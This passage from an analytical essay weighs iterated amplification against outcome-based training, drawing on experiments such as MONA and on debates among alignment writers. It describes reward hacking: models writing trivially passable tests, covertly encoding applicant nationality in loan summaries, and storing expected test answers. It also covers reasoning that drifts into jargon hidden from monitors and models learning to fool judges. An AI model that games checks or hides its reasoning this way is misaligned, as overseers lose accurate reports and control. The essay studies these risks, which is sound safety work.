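RLM-27B, the version trained by imitation, scored highest, but its ways of splitting tasks came from Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Opus 5.5 examined separate examples of each kind of task, proposed a program for splitting it, and built synthetic practice tasks that the program could solve. Qwen3.8-27B then attempted these practice tasks with the program as a hint. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab selected attempts based on each attempt's score and a language model's verdict, and trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate them. RLM-27B's training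 examples were therefore selected partly on outcomes.

A final experiment joined four tasks into a chain, in which each right answer unlocked the next task. RLM-27B solved the individual tasks 97.5% of the time, so it should have completed about 90% of the chains if the tasks did not interfere with each other. It completed 55.2%, because it usually worked through all four tasks in one growing history. Telling it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the system lowered the completion rate to 47.2%, but training it on examples of doing so raised the rate to 77.5%. Evidently, a model needs practice in handing off tasks, not just instructions to do so. The experiment also confirmed each right answer before the model moved on, a check that many real tasks would not provide.

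### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a reinforcement learning method from Google DeepMind that rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead favours actions with a high total of immediate and expected later rewards. Under MONA, the model can still learn long plans, provided the overseer sees the point of each step.

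MONA is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Under MONA, the reward for the program did not affect how the model learned to write the tests. The MONA model received a lower measured reward than the ordinary model, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

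In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

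Both methods received the same rewards in these experiments and differed only in how many earlier steps a later reward could reinforce. This is good evidence that limiting selection to single steps can remove one kind of cheating, although the language-model tasks had only two steps. The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues rewarded the summary based on a measured result, a frozen model's loan decision, instead of the overseer's forecast.

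MONA still selects on outcomes within a step, so a model could write a program that stores the expected answer to each test. Gemini had already received a good deal of reinforcement learning, so the experiments do not show what a model could do without it.

MONA is expected to limit a model's ability. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so MONA would have had trouble teaching it. Farquhar and colleagues still expect MONA could train models to exceed human ability, because people can often recognise a good step they would not have thought of. Their experiments did not test this on a task where the best plan was beyond the overseer's understanding.

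### Who finds the split

| System | Source of the split | Earlier use of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| MAKER, Towers of Hanoi | The researchers | Researchers compared candidate models with known answers |
| MAKER, multiplication | The model, by vote | Same model |
| Recursive GPT-5.2 | The model, with or without hints | The model is a reasoning model |
| Recursive Qwen3-30B | The model | Outcome training on short tasks |
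| RLM-27B | Claude Opus 5.5 | Imitation of attempts selected partly by score |
| MONA | The researchers, who fixed the steps | Earlier reinforcement learning, then rewards within each step |

The successful cases suggest that a task splits well when the model can do each piece with only a short summary of the work so far. In the Towers of Hanoi, the disks' positions and the last move are enough. In OOLONG, the model can handle most lines without information about the others. The pieces must also be easy enough that the model's most common answer is right.

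Splitting a problem works less well when choosing the pieces is the hard part. A mathematician can divide a proof into lemmas only after seeing which lemmas would be enough, and a vote among models that have not identified those lemmas will not produce them. GPT-5.2's results in mathematics fit this explanation, though poor management of the calls may have caused some of its failures. None of these systems invented an unfamiliar way to split a hard research problem, as the Hessian-free optimization example would require.

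In these experiments, a good way to split the task came from a person, a stronger model, methods the model had probably seen in its training text, or rewards for splits that worked. Rewarding splits that worked is selection on outcomes, but a little of it may be enough. In one task, outcome training on inputs of at most 64,000 tokens taught the Qwen3 model a way of splitting that also worked on inputs of two to four million tokens, so developers needed to check results only on the short versions. This requires a short version that splits in the same way as the long one, and an open research problem may not have one.

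## What does the evidence imply for iterated amplification?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, has observed that language models have learned from almost everything people have written, yet AI companies seem to improve them mainly through outcome training, not by amplifying the models' own reasoning. He asked whether this impression is right and, if so, why, which leads back to the original dispute. One possibility is that language models have a flaw in their design or training. Another is that human reasoning is the problem, in which case even HCH would never have worked. A third is that no reasoner can reach arbitrary ability through iteration alone.

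The impression is broadly right about what companies do. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called outcome training the new major stage in building language models, in a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025). But companies' spending is weak evidence that amplification can't work. In the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes's July 2026 post, one reader asked why companies would spend a fifth or more of their training computation on rewards that carry so little information. Another answered that the choice depends on how much the next unit of computation adds in each use. By that reader's figures, ten times as much pretraining removes only about 11% of the error that pretraining can still remove, so the next unit may add more in an alternative that is inefficient overall. Writing a program to check a mathematical answer also takes much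 less human effort than writing out the solution. Companies would have these reasons to choose outcome training whether or not amplification could also work.

### What thinking cannot replace

One reply to Dai was that reasoning can help people use the information they have but cannot make up for missing evidence. Enough work may recover the meaning of an encrypted message, because the message contains it, but no amount of work will reveal which way up a coin landed in a locked box. This limit is severe in chaotic systems. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments a million times as precise would extend the forecast by about 40 days, or 20 doublings, and more thought cannot replace those measurements. Another point in the same reply was that it often takes far less effort to go and look than to work something out.

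This is a serious problem for a tree of people who think about medicine or economic policy without running experiments. It matters much less in mathematics, where a proof needs no new measurements, so it would not explain a failure to invent something like Hessian-free optimization. A tree could also request experiments and pass on the results like any other fact. This is technically outcome search, because the results help choose among theories, but it favours accurate theories rather than ones that please an overseer.

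Another reply was that the problem lies in how the copies communicate. In HCH they exchange only written messages, whereas a person who thinks for longer keeps the intuitions they built up along the way. Others thought that current language models had a flaw that developers could fix, though probably not just by adding more human text. One of them estimated that the web has no more than about 160 trillion tokens of high-quality text. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so training data could grow roughly tenfold at most.

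Dai's last possibility is therefore true for many questions about the world but still open for mathematics. The experiments can be read in three ways, depending on what one thinks the rewards contributed.

### The critics' reading

1. Imitating human text takes a model only about as far as people have already gone.
2. Going further has required selection on outcomes.
3. Selection strong enough to go much further will also find ways to score well that nobody wanted.
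4. Amplification must therefore either stall near the human level or bring back the danger it was meant to avoid.

The claim about selection fits the systems that developers have built. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof and o3 all depended on selection, and models that learned strong reasoning by imitation alone had teachers trained on outcomes. But this doesn't show that every other method would have failed, since few developers had a reason to avoid an easy check when one was available.

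The claim about imitation is less secure. A reader of another post by Byrnes pointed out that people invented writing without anyone to copy, so a perfect imitation of people should be able to invent things too. Byrnes replied that models are good at imitating what a person knows, but not how the person learns. After training on the diaries of 1,000 people who spent a month on category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, a model could explain category theory and reproduce the usual beginners' mistakes. Byrnes doubts that it could also invent a new field.

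### The defenders' reading

1. A base model already takes the right steps some of the time.
2. Rewards mostly teach it when to take which step.
3. A trusted overseer, helped by copies of the model, could make those choices by judging steps.
4. Amplification could therefore reach similar ability without selection on final results.

Studies of small models support the first two claims fairly well. Sharpening a base model without rewards achieved much of the usual gain on easier mathematics, and taking about one token in 25 from a trained model achieved most of the gain on harder problems. But the knowledge of when to intervene came from a model trained on outcomes, so the evidence is weaker for the claim that an overseer could supply it. Scorers trained on human judgements of steps worked well in school and competition mathematics, where people can recognise a good step, although final answers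 influenced those experiments too.

Requiring every step to be acceptable can also leave a model too few examples to learn from. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made this point in early 2025 about hard problems on which only one attempt in 1,000 reaches the right answer. Successful attempts may wander, skip steps or switch languages. If a developer also demanded a valid formal proof each time, those 1,000 attempts might yield no usable example. If, for example, only one success in 100 met the stricter standard, the developer would need 100,000 attempts per usable example. Gwern suggested letting the model first solve problems in any way it can, then retraining it under stricter rules, starting with the easiest problems and working back up to the hard ones. This might produce reasoning that people can follow, but the model would still have gained its ability from training on outcomes.

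Trusted steps may also be too slow to compete. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* estimated how much longer a company would take to build an aligned general AI by amplification than an unaligned one by any method. The commenter gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30% at most ten times as long, and 60% at most 100 times as long, reasoning that a rival could copy the scheme, replace its restricted training step with an unrestricted one, and get a stronger system. Christiano had been more hopeful, giving perhaps a 50% chance that the strategy could eventually train benign agents as good as the best available. These were personal guesses made years before reasoning models, but the competitive problem remains.

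### Outcome training as an amplification loop

1. Amplification uses extra computation to get better answers than the model gives directly.
2. Distillation trains the model to give those answers directly.
3. Outcome training does both, over and over.
4. The success of reasoning models is therefore evidence that loops of this kind raise ability.

One of the replies to Dai said much the same, arguing that a lot of the gain from outcome training comes from working something out slowly and then learning to do it faster. In January 2025, Gwern had proposed a larger version of this loop, in which much of the value of a reasoning model such as o1 lay in producing training data for its successor. When o1 reached a right answer after many wrong turns, OpenAI could delete the wrong turns and train the next model on the clean solution. That model would start with better intuition, search more effectively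 and solve harder problems, and those solutions would supply the next round of data.

Gwern argued that developers need both steps of the loop, search and training. Longer search improves results immediately, but the gains soon flatten, as Jones's experiments with Hex suggest, and developers then need a smarter model to improve the search. A laboratory might therefore keep its most expensive models private and use them to train cheaper ones for the public.

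Gwern was guessing about OpenAI's methods, but later research has built explicit loops. *RISE* (2026) updates the teacher in each round as the student improves, so distillation can produce continued improvement rather than just compress a model once. It outperformed outcome training alone in mathematics, science, programming and tasks with several rounds of action.

The resemblance to amplification is real, but the two loops decide differently what the model learns.

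| | Iterated amplification | Outcome training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the better answer | A person splits the question and combines the answers | The model reasons at length and makes many attempts |
| What decides which answer to reinforce | The judgement of the person, helped by copies of the model | An automatic check of the final answer |
| What the model may learn by mistake | Errors that the person and the copies fail to notice | Anything that makes passing the check more likely |
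| Where it applies | Questions that people can split | Questions with answers that a program can check |

Christiano's case for the safety of iterated amplification depends on who makes the decisions. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* contrasts agents that optimize a reward with AlphaGo Zero, which repeatedly applies a procedure for improving its own play and moves towards a point where the procedure no longer changes it. If each round preserved the model's good intentions, the finished system would have them too. A checker that sees only final answers can't provide that assurance, because confirming that an answer is right shows nothing about the model's intentions. Reasoning models are therefore good evidence that repeated improvement can raise ability, but poor evidence that a trusted overseer can direct the process safely.

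These results also provide little evidence about tasks where answers can't be checked. Several people asked Gwern what would provide the feedback in fields other than mathematics and programming. One suggestion was to score a summary by how well someone could reconstruct the book from it. This is easy to measure but would favour summaries crammed with detail over ones that tell readers what they need to know. Gwern had similar doubts even about mathematics, because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving.

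One commenter thought that the supply of problems would also run out, since people have to write questions with known answers. On this view, if a famous open problem were about 1,000 times as hard as anything people could annotate, this kind of training would never solve it. AI has since settled the invariant subspace problem, whose answer nobody knew. Either such differences in difficulty are smaller than the commenter feared, or models can learn to solve problems much harder than those people can supply answers for.

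Another worry is that the loop soon leaves the model with nothing new to learn. Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with reinforcement-trained ones when given enough attempts. One reader concluded that outcome training could not drive a loop of amplification and distillation because it did not truly amplify anything, but became less sure after noticing that the study had used fairly small models. If rewards only make existing solutions more reliable, defenders of iterated amplification can hope to replace the rewards with trusted judgement, but reasoning models then provide less support for the idea that such loops can continue for long. Someone who cites the same experiments to argue both that rewards can be replaced and that the loop can continue has to explain what keeps it going.

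### Byrnes's sealed box

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes argues that no amount of imitation can keep such a loop going indefinitely. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) Byrnes sees only two practical ways for an AI system to do very impressive things. Either it imitates people who can do them, or something searches for actions that bring about a desired result.

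To separate the two, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world, opening it thousands of years later, and asking whether they had made progress comparable to what people have made since 30,000 BC, when nobody had writing or mathematics. The models would need ways to store new ideas and decide which ones to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects that their mistakes would accumulate until the project failed. The rule for keeping ideas must therefore depend on the ideas' consequences. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from people would become a shrinking part of what they knew, and the selection rule would shape nearly all of their knowledge.

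One objector described what was essentially amplification, in which a model could think for a long time, write down its best conclusions, and train on them. Byrnes answered that the model would also train on its mistakes, become more confident in them and build on them. The objector replied that random mistakes would do little harm, that a better model might recognise the systematic ones, and that there could be a "basin of reasonableness" in which a model is sensible enough to keep correcting itself.

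A simple calculation shows why both outcomes are plausible. Suppose that in each round, every mistake the model fails to catch leads to half a new mistake on average. If the model catches 40% of its mistakes, 100 of them become 60, and the 60 grow to 90. The number falls by a tenth each round, so it levels off even with a steady supply of fresh mistakes. If the model catches only 30%, 100 mistakes become 70 and then 105, and after 100 rounds there are about 130 times as many as at the start. A small difference in self-correction therefore decides whether mistakes level off or keep multiplying, and nobody knows which would happen with a language model over thousands of rounds. In experiments with sharpening, a second round seemed to offer little further gain, but that method relied on the model's confidence and not on careful criticism of its own work.

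### Notes, textbooks and changing the weights

Byrnes also doubts that a model could store whole new fields in written notes. In the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to consult, and predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The model passes its text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication, and there may be too few layers to do all this from scratch. Writing notes would give the model more text to consult without adding layers.

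One reader replied that notes can carry a conclusion from the last layer back to the first, so the model doesn't have to start from scratch each time. Outcome training might also teach it to write explanations that suit its own early layers and to look for a better explanation when one fails. The reader admitted that Byrnes's argument made this seem somewhat less likely, but thought that models might automate AI research without inventing anything as major as linear algebra. Another reader pointed to work by Sakana, a Japanese AI company, on networks that turn a document into a small change in a model's weights. Byrnes did not consider this real continual learning.

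The same difficulty applies to HCH. Byrnes imagines a series of capable adults, born a century before linear algebra, who each get one hour to advance it and can leave notes for the next. They would fail, because nobody can absorb so many connected ideas in an hour, however good the notes are. But iterated amplification also changes the model's weights in each round of distillation, so a concept that took one round to work out could be familiar in the next. Byrnes allows that a system which repeatedly collects data and retrains itself might learn this way, but its learning would come from the retraining program and not from imitation. It would then depend on what the program keeps from each round.

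### Whether the selection has to be ruthless

Several readers accepted that a sealed box would need some test of new ideas, but not that the test would produce a ruthless system. People learn from consequences, and most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to unusual social drives that evolution built into the brain's reward system, and says nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into AI.

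Another reader suggested repeating character training throughout the process, so that the model keeps practising behaviour that fits a set of stated values. Byrnes replied that character training works because of what the model has learned from human text. If everyone on the internet lied right after promising to be honest, training a model to promise honesty would teach it to lie. As the model moved away from human text, its promises might stop matching its behaviour. A fixed judge would not solve the problem either, since a strongly trained model would eventually find ways to fool it.

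Byrnes makes a good case that long-running progress needs a standard outside the system's own opinions, but it is less clear that the standard must reward control over the world. Models in the box could test proofs with a checker and physical theories with experiments, and neither test rewards flattery. Byrnes accepts that people update their beliefs by comparing predictions with observations, but argues that this does not determine what to do in a new field. Even someone who only thinks must choose which idea to pursue next, and that choice needs some measure of value. But a measure such as "this lemma made five proofs shorter" is much narrower than a general desire to get one's way.

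### What outcome training does to readable reasoning

An overseer can judge a model's steps only if the written reasoning means what it appears to mean. In *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that outcome training puts this at risk. When GPT-4 reasons step by step, the text helps mainly because the model interprets its own words roughly as people would. But o1's training rewarded any pattern in the text that led to better answers. That pattern could be sound argument, or it could be a phrase that happens to put the model in a useful state. A reader might not notice such a phrase, and in principle the model could develop a private language.

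Demski is concerned about losing the ordinary human concepts that language models absorbed almost by accident. Nobody knows how to define these concepts formally, but because GPT-4 has absorbed them, it doesn't propose killing every living thing when someone asks for a plan to eliminate cancer. The concepts do not hold up well under strong optimization, much as an image classifier can fail on a picture that someone has altered to fool it.

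One commenter ranked four kinds of system from safest to least safe, and expected their abilities to run in exactly the opposite order:

1. Pretrained models with a little training on human feedback, organised by a lot of outside software
2. Models trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep the text faithful
3. The same models without those measures, whose text turns into a specialised jargon
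4. Models that pass their internal states forward without having to write words

Iterated amplification is closest to the safest and least capable kind. The commenter expected companies to move down the list, but hoped research on faithful reasoning could keep them at the second kind for a while. Another reader was more optimistic, arguing that models trained to reason aloud could be safer than the alternatives if their text stayed faithful.

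Others hoped that judging each step would keep the text from misleading readers. Demski replied that a judge who rewards understandable text can still miss a hidden pattern in it. Having another model paraphrase each step would remove such patterns only if the paraphraser varied the wording enough and resisted manipulation. One participant thought that in mathematics any new language would remain intelligible, because automatic proof checks would keep it tied to valid arguments. Another cited Shinichi Mochizuki's proposed proof of the abc conjecture, which is written in something like mathematical English but is very hard to follow.

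The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" in its reasoning. One analysis attributed much of the repetition to later safety training, but found that new terms and meanings had appeared before that stage. Another researcher found o3's reasoning harder to read than that of any other model they had worked with. Many other models reason in clear prose, but their developers may have trained them to do so, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they did.

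Byrnes takes the fact that language models' reasoning is still readable as a sign that rewards have not transformed the models. Someone who starts number theory as a teenager and masters advanced mathematics years later will write notes that their younger self could not read, but the models' reasoning has not changed that much. A reader objected that text can stay readable while leaving out important steps or using words in new senses, and Byrnes agreed that both were possible. The reader's point matters more for amplification, because an overseer who misunderstands the steps will approve the wrong ones even if every sentence looks normal.

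### Whether search is needed and whether it is dangerous

The claim that great ability needs outcome search and the claim that this search is dangerous require different evidence, and either could be true without the other. People on both sides often treat them as one conclusion.

| | The search is manageable | The search is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Great ability needs outcome search | Developers can combine amplification with limited, well-checked search | The critics are right, and amplification cannot avoid the danger |
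| Great ability does not need it | Developers can choose either method | Amplification is the safer method, but rivals may still use outcome search |

The experiments with sampling, tree search and outcome training mostly concern the first conclusion. The danger depends on other things, including how strong the search is, whether its objective can be gamed, and what actions the system can take. The chess computer Deep Blue chose moves purely to win, but it could not blackmail an opponent because it considered only chess moves. Byrnes is happy with ruthless search in chess and chip design, but expects companies to want systems that can run a business for years, where the available actions include deception and coercion.

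A stronger search can be riskier even with the same checker, because best-of-n can multiply the probability of a harmful answer that fools the checker by up to n. Outcome training has no such fixed limit, because each rewarded success makes similar answers more likely in later attempts. An exact proof checker greatly reduces this risk, because a proof that passes is valid no matter how many candidates the search tried.

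These distinctions favour a mixed design that limits outcome search to tasks with exact checks and relies on trusted judgement to decide how to use the results. Christiano's side had already allowed for some search in 2018. But such a design would still need a model whose good behaviour survives reward training, and o3's increasing attention to its grader suggests this is not automatic. In the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, a reader observed that nobody has a reasonable bound on how quickly reward training erodes a model's earlier niceness. Byrnes, who thinks rewards still contribute relatively little, could not derive one from first principles either.
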